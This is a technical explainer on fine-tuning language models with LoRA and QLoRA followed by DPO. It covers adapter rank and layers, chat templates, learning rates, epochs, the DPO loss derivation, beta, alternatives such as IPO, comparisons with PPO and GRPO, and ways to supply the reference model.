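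The choice of layers matters more than either number. Hu and colleagues recommended adapters for the attention matrices only, and many people followed them. Dettmers and colleagues found that adapters on just the query and value matrices could not match full fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, but adapters on every linear layer could. Thinking Machines Lab showed that attention-only adapters don't do worse just because they have fewer parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention adapters of rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128, though both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further gain in the lab's tests, but it did in those of Dettmers and colleagues.

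Some of Hugging Face's sample configurations still list only the query and value matrices. At rank 16 on Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces the adapter parameters from 42 million to 6.8 million, but the saving of about 0.4 GB is rarely worth it.

### Turning examples into training text

A chat template converts each prompt and answer into a single sequence of tokens, which the Thinking Machines Lab documentation calls rendering. The template inserts special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends, where the model's turn begins and where the answer stops. SFT, DPO and the finished application must all use the same template, because a model trained with one set of markers may answer badly with another. If the template omits the marker at the end of the answer, or a length limit cuts it off, the model never learns when to stop and tends to run on after a good answer. Dropping examples that are too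 long is therefore safer than shortening them.

A pretrained model may have had little or no training on a template's special tokens, and adapters on the linear layers do not change those tokens' embeddings. The software can train the embedding and output tables in full, but on Llama 3.1 8B this would need 12.6 GB of memory, more than the rest of the training run. Choosing a template whose special tokens the model has already been trained on avoids the problem.

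The software then computes the SFT loss on the answer tokens only, usually as an average per token. The prompt still goes through the model, since the answer depends on it, but its tokens are left out of the loss. Without this masking, in an example with a 300-token prompt and a 50-token answer, six sevenths of the tokens counted in the loss would train the model to predict what users write. Dettmers and colleagues trained only on the response wherever their datasets separated it from the instruction. The exception was their Guanaco chatbots, which they trained on whole conversations, including the user's turns.

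Some training software doesn't mask prompts by default, so it helps to print one prepared example and check which tokens count toward the loss. If the loss averages over all answer tokens in a batch, a 400-token answer has eight times the influence of a 50-token one. If a dataset has a few very long answers, the model will mostly learn to write like them.

### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

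The learning rate sets how far each update moves the adapters. Hugging Face suggests 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT with LoRA, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. According to the Thinking Machines Lab primer, people often keep the lower rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly.

The tenfold ratio is an experimental finding. Thinking Machines Lab tested a range of learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, but says it has no adequate theory for this. O'Neill and colleagues found a larger ratio, about 33, with a best LoRA rate of 10⁻³ for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, found a much lower best rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for a 400-million-parameter model trained to recognise unsafe prompts.

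Most of this twentyfold spread in learning rates probably reflects different scaling. Alderete and colleagues multiplied BA by 16, which at their rank of 16 corresponds to α = 256 in the usual formula, while O'Neill and colleagues used α = 32. A larger α calls for a lower learning rate, and adjusting for the eightfold difference leaves a gap of about 2.5 times, presumably due to the model and the task. A learning rate copied from another project is of little use without its α. With α = 32, one can start at 2 × 10⁻⁴, then try 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and keep whichever gives the lowest loss on held-out answers.

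A much higher learning rate is risky. At 3 × 10⁻³, Llama 3.1 8B ended with a higher held-out loss than the untrained model in 16 of O'Neill and colleagues' runs. They also found that the rate should fall during training. At 10⁻³, gradually lowering the rate beat keeping it constant in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.045 nats, several times the effect of any change in rank.

Tuning the learning rate also seems more worthwhile than switching to an improved version of LoRA. Lee and colleagues tuned the rate separately for plain LoRA and nine variants, and the best scores were within 1–2% of one another. Of the 64 earlier studies they checked, 46 had used a single fixed learning rate, so many of the reported improvements may have appeared only because that rate suited one method better than another.

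Batch size is the number of examples used for each update. A small GPU can process one or two examples at a time, add up the gradients, and update the adapters after, say, 16 examples. This gives a batch size of 16 without needing the memory to process all 16 at once. However, Thinking Machines Lab found that, on 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. Hugging Face suggests keeping the batch size below 32.

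An epoch is one pass through the dataset. With 5,000 examples and a batch of 16, two epochs make 625 updates. One or two epochs are usual before preference training. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), for example, uses two epochs of SFT and one of DPO. O'Neill and colleagues trained for up to eight epochs and found that the held-out loss reached its lowest point by about the second in every run. By the eighth, it had risen by 40–120% on the harder tasks. Adding new examples worked better than repeating old ones. One pass over 10,000 examples gave a lower held-out loss than two passes over 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

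### Checking the model on held-out answers

To notice any of this, the practitioner has to set aside some examples before training, perhaps 5–10%, and make sure that none also appears in the training set. Published datasets can contain such overlap. In the safety dataset that Alderete and colleagues used, 219 of the 1,964 test examples had the same prompt as a training example, and 34 of those were labeled differently in the two sets.

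The model's loss on the held-out answers before training provides a baseline. If training lowers that loss from, say, 1.2 to 0.9 nats per token, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 0.30 to 0.41. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is memorising its examples.

The held-out loss is a good guide for choosing the learning rate and batch size, but a poor one for choosing the model family or the number of epochs. When O'Neill and colleagues varied only the learning rate and batch size, runs with a lower loss generally also produced better answers according to the customers' own evaluations. But on some tasks, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of the same size and still scored worse. Between the second and eighth epochs, the loss rose while the quality of the answers stayed level or improved, but the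 models became worse at following general instructions. Evaluating a model therefore requires generating some answers and reading them, including answers to a few prompts unrelated to the task.

### Whether QLoRA matches full fine-tuning

Dettmers and colleagues claim that QLoRA preserves the full performance of 16-bit fine-tuning. They tested this directly for small models by training RoBERTa-large on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and T5 models on Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks with written instructions. The T5 scores measure how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces.

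| Model | Full fine-tuning, 16-bit | LoRA, 16-bit | QLoRA with NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 88.6 | 88.8 | Not reported (88.6 with FP4) |
| T5, 80 million | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| T5, 250 million | 42.2 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| T5, 780 million | 47.3 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 54.9 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| T5, 11 billion | 62.0 (published figure, not rerun) | 60.7 | 60.9 |

QLoRA matches full fine-tuning for models of up to 3 billion parameters. At 11 billion, both kinds of adapter score more than a point lower than full fine-tuning, but the full fine-tuning score comes from earlier work, so the training set-up may have differed.

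The researchers trained adapters for LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and FLAN v2, and tested the models on the MMLU exam. Average accuracy was 53.0% with 16-bit LoRA, 52.2% with QLoRA in FP4 (a 4-bit floating-point format) and 53.1% with QLoRA in NF4. This is good evidence that the adapters make up for NF4's rounding errors. The researchers had no full fine-tuning runs to compare with at this scale, so concluding that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning requires assuming that LoRA does so in large models.

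MMLU is also a weak test of how much a model learned from its examples. LLaMA 65B scored 63.4% with no fine-tuning and 61.8% after training on Alpaca, in both 16 bits and NF4. A score that training barely affects can show that compression did little harm, but not that two methods learn equally well. The clearest improvement came from training the 7B model on FLAN v2, which raised its score from 35.1% to 45.6% with 16-bit LoRA and to 44.5% with NF4. Individual results vary by about a point in either direction, so this 1.1-point gap doesn't mean much by itself.

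### When LoRA keeps up

In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested whether LoRA can match full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on Tulu 3, a dataset for following instructions, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset for reasoning. They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition, so that a bad rate would not disadvantage either method. They measured loss instead of scoring answers because loss is less noisy.

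High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner when the rank was lower. They kept learning after that point, but more slowly. The lab interprets this to mean that an adapter can store only a limited amount of information, and that LoRA matches full fine-tuning as long as the dataset stays within that limit and the adapters cover all layers. LoRA also needs only about two thirds as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning, though QLoRA loses part of this advantage because it has to unpack its weights.

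Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in the answer, since its fine-tuning service, Tinker, trains only LoRA adapters. However, O'Neill and colleagues, who work at the AI company Baseten, reached a similar result on their customer tasks. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 of their comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The difference in loss shrank from 0.008 nats in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. In a separate comparison of the models' answers, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better.

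Other results from 2026 are less favourable. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 reasoning traces (long worked solutions). Full fine-tuning averaged 44.1 on five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. With the same learning rate, rank-64 LoRA averaged 35.1. Raising the rate tenfold brought it to 39.6, which closed half the gap, and rank 256 brought it to 40.9.

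This is consistent with the Thinking Machines results, because the dataset was probably too large for the adapters. At rank 64 on every linear layer, this model's adapters have about 160 million parameters. Even if the traces averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would total 350 million tokens, more than twice what the lab's rule allows, and reasoning traces are usually longer. The batch size was 128, four times Hugging Face's suggested limit, which also puts LoRA at a disadvantage.

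In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), nine epochs of training with a rank-8 adapter substantially lowered a reasoning model's scores on two programming benchmarks, and the model did significantly worse than with full fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the adapter was too small to make the changes the data required. An adapter's small size would explain slow learning better than a drop in scores, so the number of epochs may also have contributed.

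In Alderete and colleagues' safety experiments, by contrast, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning came from the learning rate. They trained on 29,095 examples, with 15 runs for most conditions. At rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 percentage points higher. When they searched for the best rate for each method on one of their two models, the gap disappeared, with LoRA at 84.4% and full fine-tuning at 84.1%. The tenfold ratio between the two methods' rates was right for this model, but both preset rates were four times too high, which hurt LoRA much more.

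The training examples also mattered. When the second model, still at the preset rates, was trained to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, LoRA's accuracy rose by 4 points and matched that of full fine-tuning. A meaningless sentence of the same length did not help. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* also found that full fine-tuning outperformed LoRA, on a model the size of GPT-2.

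A project with a few thousand short answers, adapters on all linear layers and a tuned learning rate is well within the range where LoRA has matched full fine-tuning, but one with hundreds of thousands of long reasoning traces is not. None of these newer comparisons used a 4-bit base model, so the case for QLoRA still depends on combining their results with those of Dettmers and colleagues.

### What the second phase needs

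DPO makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones, so it helps if the SFT model could plausibly have written both. If the model gives almost no probability to the style or format of the chosen answers, the pairs mostly compare answers it would never produce. SFT on examples that resemble the chosen answers brings the model close enough for the comparison to be useful.

One can check this before DPO by comparing the average log-probability per token of the answers in some preference pairs with that of answers the model generates itself. If the model's own answers average −0.5 and the chosen answers −0.7, the two are similar. An average of −2.5 for the chosen answers corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.08 and suggests that the SFT examples and the preference pairs came from different kinds of text.

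Too much SFT can undo this preparation. As the model memorises its examples, it shifts probability from other good answers to the examples' exact wording, and the held-out loss rises. If that loss doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 nats per token, a 200-token answer becomes e²⁰ (almost 500 million) times less probable. The model's own answers also become more alike. This makes it harder to build preference pairs by sampling several answers from the SFT model, because there is little reason to prefer one near-identical answer over another. The SFT model normally serves as the reference model too, and DPO penalises moving away from it, which makes the lost variety harder to restore.

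Most of the evidence for this harm comes from reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that extra epochs of SFT kept improving scores measured right after SFT but reduced the gains from reinforcement learning, so the best model after SFT was typically not the best after both phases. *EvoLM* (2025) reports the same pattern in 1-billion-parameter models trained for up to 32 epochs on 100,000 examples. On tasks unlike the training data, performance peaked at 2 to 4 epochs. These findings probably carry over to DPO when the model generates the preference pairs, because DPO then relies on differences between the model's own answers, as reinforcement learning does.

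They may not apply when the pairs come from elsewhere. *From SFT to RL* (2026) tested DPO itself on detecting security flaws in code, using pairs built from vulnerable code and its corrected version. More epochs of SFT consistently improved results after DPO. Here the model first had to become good at a difficult task, and the variety of its answers probably mattered less.

The held-out loss is still a reasonable guide to when to stop training, usually after one or two epochs. At rank 16, an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B is only about 84 MB, so it is easy to save one after every epoch and try DPO from two of them.

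## How the DPO loss turns ranked pairs into a training signal

A preference pair records which answer is better but not by how much, and it gives no target probability for either. Rafailov and colleagues derive a loss from such pairs by starting with the RLHF objective. They solve for the best policy under any given reward, then rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of that policy.

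### A model of how people choose

The derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), here called the reward, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%. Conversely, the reward difference equals the log-odds of the choice, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that choice.

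Real preferences may not fit this model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test: for any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. A cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, fails this test, but a consistent ranking can fail too. For example, if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model requires 88% to prefer A to C. If the real figure is 75%, no set of rewards fits all three percentages.

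A larger language model doesn't help with this, because the problem comes from giving each answer a single score. But Wills and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra loss, and the part caused by inconsistent preferences shrinks to zero as the inconsistency does, so mild inconsistency does limited harm.

### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose for the moment that the reward is known. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises, for each prompt,

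average of r(x, y) over the policy's own answers − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The setting β is the price of moving away from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability times a factor that grows with the reward, divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

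To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r(x, y) and put the result into the objective. The reference model cancels and leaves

β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when π equals π*.

The derivation assumes that the reference model gives every answer some probability, however small, as ordinary language models do. It also assumes that the policy can take any form, which is an idealisation because a rank-16 adapter can represent only some policies.

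Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 20% and 80%. Let their rewards be 0.2 and 0, and let β be 0.1. The factors are e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the products are 1.478 and 0.8, and Z is 2.278. The best policy gives the answers probabilities of 65% and 35%. The first answer is now more likely than the second, but by less than if the reference model had not favored the second.

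Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10¹⁰²¹ possible answers of 200 tokens. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning to approach the optimum.

### How the unknown term cancels

Rafailov and colleagues avoid Z by solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

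The first term is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio. The second term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Both answers in a preference pair share the same prompt, so the second term cancels in the difference.

In the two-answer example, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × log(0.65/0.2) = 0.118 and 0.1 × log(0.35/0.8) = −0.082. Each is 0.082 below the true reward, but their difference is 0.2, which is exactly right, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference.

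The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy π in training and to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one. The margin is

m = β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

and the loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(m)

RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss, but with a separate network's scores in place of DPO's implicit rewards. Dropping Z loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be written in the implicit form after subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. DPO matches RLHF at the exact optimum, given preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model and enough pairs to reveal them, but an actual run stops short of that.

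### What one update does

Training follows the gradient of the loss:

∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

The optimiser moves against the gradient, so each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model affects the update only through the margin.

The factor σ(−m) is the weight of the pair. It equals the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong choice. With β = 0.1, it behaves as follows:

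| Situation | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Pair in the wrong order | −10 | +10 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| Chosen answer up, rejected answer down | +5 | −15 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Both answers down | −5 | −25 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. If the first logged loss is far from this value, something is usually wrong with the set-up. As a pair's margin grows, its weight shrinks, so training concentrates on the pairs that are still in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues tried the update without this weight and found that the model could degenerate.

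Small changes to many tokens are enough to produce a large margin, which is why the log-ratios in the table correspond to such large changes in probability. A log-ratio of −15 makes an answer about 3.3 million times less likely. Over 200 tokens, that averages −0.075 per token, which makes a typical token about 7% less likely.

### What the loss leaves open

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although the chosen answer became 148 times more likely in one and 148 times less likely in the other, because the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, notes that in practice training usually widens this difference by making rejected answers less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely. The chosen answer can also become less likely while the difference grows, which is called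 likelihood displacement.

If both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it, and the pair doesn't determine which ones. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two answers a probability of 50% each and the third 0%, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. A policy that gives the first answer 10%, the second 0% and the third 90% achieves the lowest possible loss, even though the third answer never appears in the preference data.

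That example breaks the rule that the reference model must give every answer some probability. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers, where the rule holds. DPO raised the probability of one answer that appeared in no pair from 0.11 to 0.23, while reinforcement learning kept such answers rare. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy starts to produce. DPO computes log-ratios only for the answers in its dataset, so its loss doesn't directly limit the probability of other answers.

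The margin also doesn't show which of the two answers the model is now more likely to write. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability of −60 and the chosen one, which is longer, −90. After training to a margin of 2 at β = 0.1, the gap has narrowed from 30 to 10, and the rejected answer is still e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times more likely. Training software logs the share of pairs with a positive margin as "accuracy". Wills and colleagues point out that this share measures how the policy has moved relative to the reference model, so a high value doesn't establish that the generated answers have improved.

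### What β does

In theory, β sets how far the policy should move from the reference model for a given strength of preference. The margin is β times the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. If 88% of people prefer the chosen answer, the ideal margin is 2 whatever β is, so the ideal gap is 20 at β = 0.1 and 4 at β = 0.5. A higher β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

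Hugging Face describes β as controlling the strength of the preference signal. β also controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model, and both descriptions come from the same formula. A high β turns a small change in log-ratio into a large margin, so the pair's weight falls sooner. At a log-ratio gap of 20, the weight is 0.45 with β = 0.01, 0.12 with β = 0.1 and 0.00005 with β = 0.5.

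The gradient also contains β as a factor, but Adam cancels most of its effect on training speed because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. β still determines the gap at which a pair's contribution to the gradient fades, roughly a few times 1/β.

A finite run may never reach that point. With β = 0.01, a pair's weight drops to 0.12 only when its gap reaches 200, and a short run at a low learning rate can end with almost every weight still close to 0.5. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, and lowering β further changes very little. This is one reason a β from another project may not transfer. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and say they barely tuned it.

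### When preferences are nearly certain

The ideal margin of 2 in the example depended on 12% of people disagreeing. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where nobody disagrees. The log-odds of the preference are then infinite, so the difference in reward must be infinite too, and the best policy gives the rejected answer a probability of zero. This is true for every value of β, because no finite KL penalty can outweigh an infinite reward.

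Preferences in a dataset look certain far more often than they are. Most pairs have a single label, so 100% of the recorded votes favor the chosen answer. Even with three labels per pair, an answer that 80% of people prefer gets all three votes about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When all the labels for a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and never reaches a minimum.

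Azar and colleagues showed this on a toy problem with three answers. The training data contained one comparison for each pair, with A preferred to B, B to C and A to C. After 18,000 updates, the DPO policy produced only A at every regularisation strength they tried.

In theory, RLHF and DPO share a problem when one response in a pair is always preferred. Fitting those labels perfectly requires an infinite reward gap, which makes the KL penalty ineffective. "A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF avoids this in practice because its reward model is regularised and never fits the labels perfectly, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy during reinforcement learning. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it loses this incidental protection.

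The argument concerns the limit of indefinite training with a policy that can treat each pair separately. One epoch of adapter training is far from that limit. The adapters share their parameters across all prompts, so a change that widens one margin may narrow another. The objection therefore matters most with small datasets and repeated epochs, where the model can fit each pair individually.

Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which gives the gap a finite target. If h is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, then

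L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))²

(The IPO paper writes τ for β.) At β = 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5, so its loss widens a gap of 2 and narrows a gap of 20. DPO's loss never narrows a gap. If two answers start out equally likely and one is always preferred, the optimal IPO policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. The optimal DPO policy gives it 100% in both cases.

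Label smoothing keeps DPO's loss but treats each label as having a small chance ε of being wrong:

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the ideal margin m is 2.2, which at β = 0.1 is a log-ratio gap of 22. Hugging Face's trainer also has a "robust" loss that uses a label-smoothing setting, but it subtracts a share of the reversed pair's loss instead of adding it. This corrects for wrong labels on average, but the margin then has no finite target.

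The simplest remedy is early stopping, which Azar and colleagues mention as standard practice. The loss on held-out pairs shows when to stop. A pair that the model orders wrongly with a margin of −10 adds about 10 to the total loss, as much as 14 pairs with a margin of zero, so overconfident errors soon raise the average.

There is little evidence that changing the loss improves a language model in practice. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), using plain DPO and 19 variants of preference training, including IPO and a conservative version of DPO, with five runs each. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than plain DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. In a separate comparison across model sizes, IPO scored higher than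 DPO at 1.5 billion parameters (52.2% against 49.1%) but lower at 7 billion (81.4% against 83.9%). Someone with a working DPO set-up probably has more to gain from better pairs and a sensible stopping point than from changing the loss.

### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The first was a controlled test of whether DPO optimises the objective it was derived from. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, had it complete 25,000 review openings four times each, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive completion in each pair. The classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure both the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model.

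Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. Since both methods optimise the same objective, this result reflects how well each one does so, at least on a small, clean problem.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, using an existing set of human preferences. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0 (higher temperatures make the text more random), DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's declined less. Further SFT on only the chosen summaries barely improved the starting model.

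To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers asked people to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's. The raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's choices matched the raters' in 67% of these comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65%). On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO's won 26%.

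The third task, single-turn dialogue, used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations with human preferences. No suitable SFT model existed, so the team first trained Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers and then applied DPO, the same order as in the QLoRA pipeline. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's chosen answers. It matched or exceeded a compute-intensive method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

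The dialogue test had no proper comparison with reinforcement learning. The team tried a publicly available PPO model but could not get it to outperform the untrained Pythia, so they used the 128-answer method as a rough substitute for PPO. The evidence that DPO was at least as good as PPO therefore came from one artificial task and one real one, and it depended on how well the PPO baselines were tuned.

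### Later comparisons with reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues showed in 2024 how much tuning matters for PPO. On the easiest of a set of programming problems, PPO with a small batch lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 18.0%. With a larger batch and two other changes, the model scored 44.4%. Tuned PPO also did better than DPO on dialogue, where GPT-4 preferred its answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%.

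DPO's worst result was on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The model solved 15.2% of them after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO, when it wrote meaningless code fragments. The DPO pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not the model's own attempts. In a separate safety experiment, SFT on the preference dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the share of safe responses from 55.4% to 71.8%. Both results fit the advice to bring the SFT model close to the chosen answers before DPO.

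With general-purpose data, the difference was smaller. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on five datasets. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets.

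Much of DPO's disadvantage seems to come from training on a fixed set of answers rather than from the loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared ordinary DPO with a version of online DPO that used new pairs at every step. It also tested GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

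| Method | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Online DPO did as well as GRPO, using the same kind of loss that had fallen behind on fixed pairs. The model that generates the answers didn't need updating at every step; updating it only once every 100 steps gave 58.9% on the mathematics problems. These runs used at least 40 data-centre GPUs, but the result suggests that a small project could take a cheaper approach by training on one batch of pairs, generating new answers with the improved model, having them ranked, and training again.

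In results from 2026, how DPO compares with other methods depends on the task and the size of the model. In Li's study, the best reinforcement-learning method scored 58.0% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. On a harder mathematics test, these three methods and two others scored within 0.54 points of one another. At 7 billion parameters, where Li trained rank-16 adapters and did not run reinforcement learning, DPO scored 83.9% and SFT 76.4%. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge whether code is correct, reports that DPO rivalled fully online GRPO at the larger model sizes. The study built its DPO pairs from 100 sampled answers per prompt, scored automatically, and drew the incorrect answers evenly from models of different sizes.

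## Starting the second phase: which model is the reference

After the first phase, the SFT model exists only as the frozen 4-bit base model with a small adapter switched on. DPO should normally use this combination as its reference. Switching the adapter off is the least resource-intensive way to get a reference, but if it is still the adapter from SFT, the reference becomes the base model without SFT. Training doesn't crash, so the mistake is easy to miss.

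### What the finished model inherits from the reference

DPO's best policy is the reference model reweighted by the reward, so it keeps the reference model's behaviour wherever the rewards make no difference. Suppose SFT raised the share of answers in a fixed format from 10% to 95%. If every chosen and rejected answer has that format, the pairs contain no information about whether to keep it. Assuming the rewards favour neither formatted nor unformatted answers, the best policy uses the format 95% of the time with the SFT model as the reference, and 10% of the time with the base model.

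An actual run probably wouldn't fall back to 10%, because the policy starts as the SFT model either way and the DPO loss uses the reference only to compute margins for the pairs in the dataset. A wrong reference changes how large an update each pair produces and when those updates become negligible.

### Four ways to supply the reference

The memory figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which takes up 5.7 GB in NF4, with a rank-16 adapter of 84 MB.

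The most direct approach is to load the whole SFT model twice and train only one copy, which takes another 5.7 GB of memory. Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows how to load the reference in 8 bits, which saves memory when the policy is in 16 bits. In a QLoRA run, an 8-bit reference would be larger than the 4-bit policy and a slightly different model.

Such differences add up over a long answer. NF4 rounding, for example, raised Llama 3.2 3B's loss on Wikipedia text by about 0.058 nats per token. If a 4-bit policy's log-probabilities were lower than its 16-bit reference's by this much per token, a 300-token chosen answer would start with a log-ratio of about −17 and a 100-token rejected answer with one of about −6. At β = 0.1, the margin would be about −1.15 before any DPO training.

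The second option is to merge the SFT adapter into the base weights and train a new adapter on top, as LLUMI's developers did. Switching off the new adapter gives the merged SFT model, so the reference takes no extra memory. But Hugging Face wrote in its 2024 documentation that the best way to merge is to expand the base model to 16 bits first. The merged model then either stays at 16.1 GB or has to be quantized to 4 bits again, which adds some rounding error. The new adapter also has to be used with the merged model, because loading it onto the original base model leaves out the SFT training.

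Loading the SFT adapter twice avoids both problems. One copy trains while the other stays frozen, and the software switches between them on the same 4-bit base. The frozen copy has no gradients or optimiser states, so it adds only 84 MB.

Finally, the reference can be a stored list of numbers. DPO needs only two log-probabilities from the reference for each pair, one for the chosen answer and one for the rejected answer. The software can compute them with the SFT adapter switched on and store them before the first update. The values for 10,000 pairs take up about 80 KB. They go out of date if the text changes, and the model-training service Fireworks AI advises keeping the base model, tokeniser and rendering consistent with them. Hugging Face's trainer can't precompute them for streamed datasets.

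| Arrangement | Extra memory for the reference | Match with the SFT model | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the model | 5.7 GB | Exact if both are in 4 bits | Loading the copies at different precisions |
| Merge, then train a new adapter | None in 4 bits; keeping the merged model in 16 bits adds 10.4 GB | Slightly off after rounding again | Loading the new adapter onto the original base |
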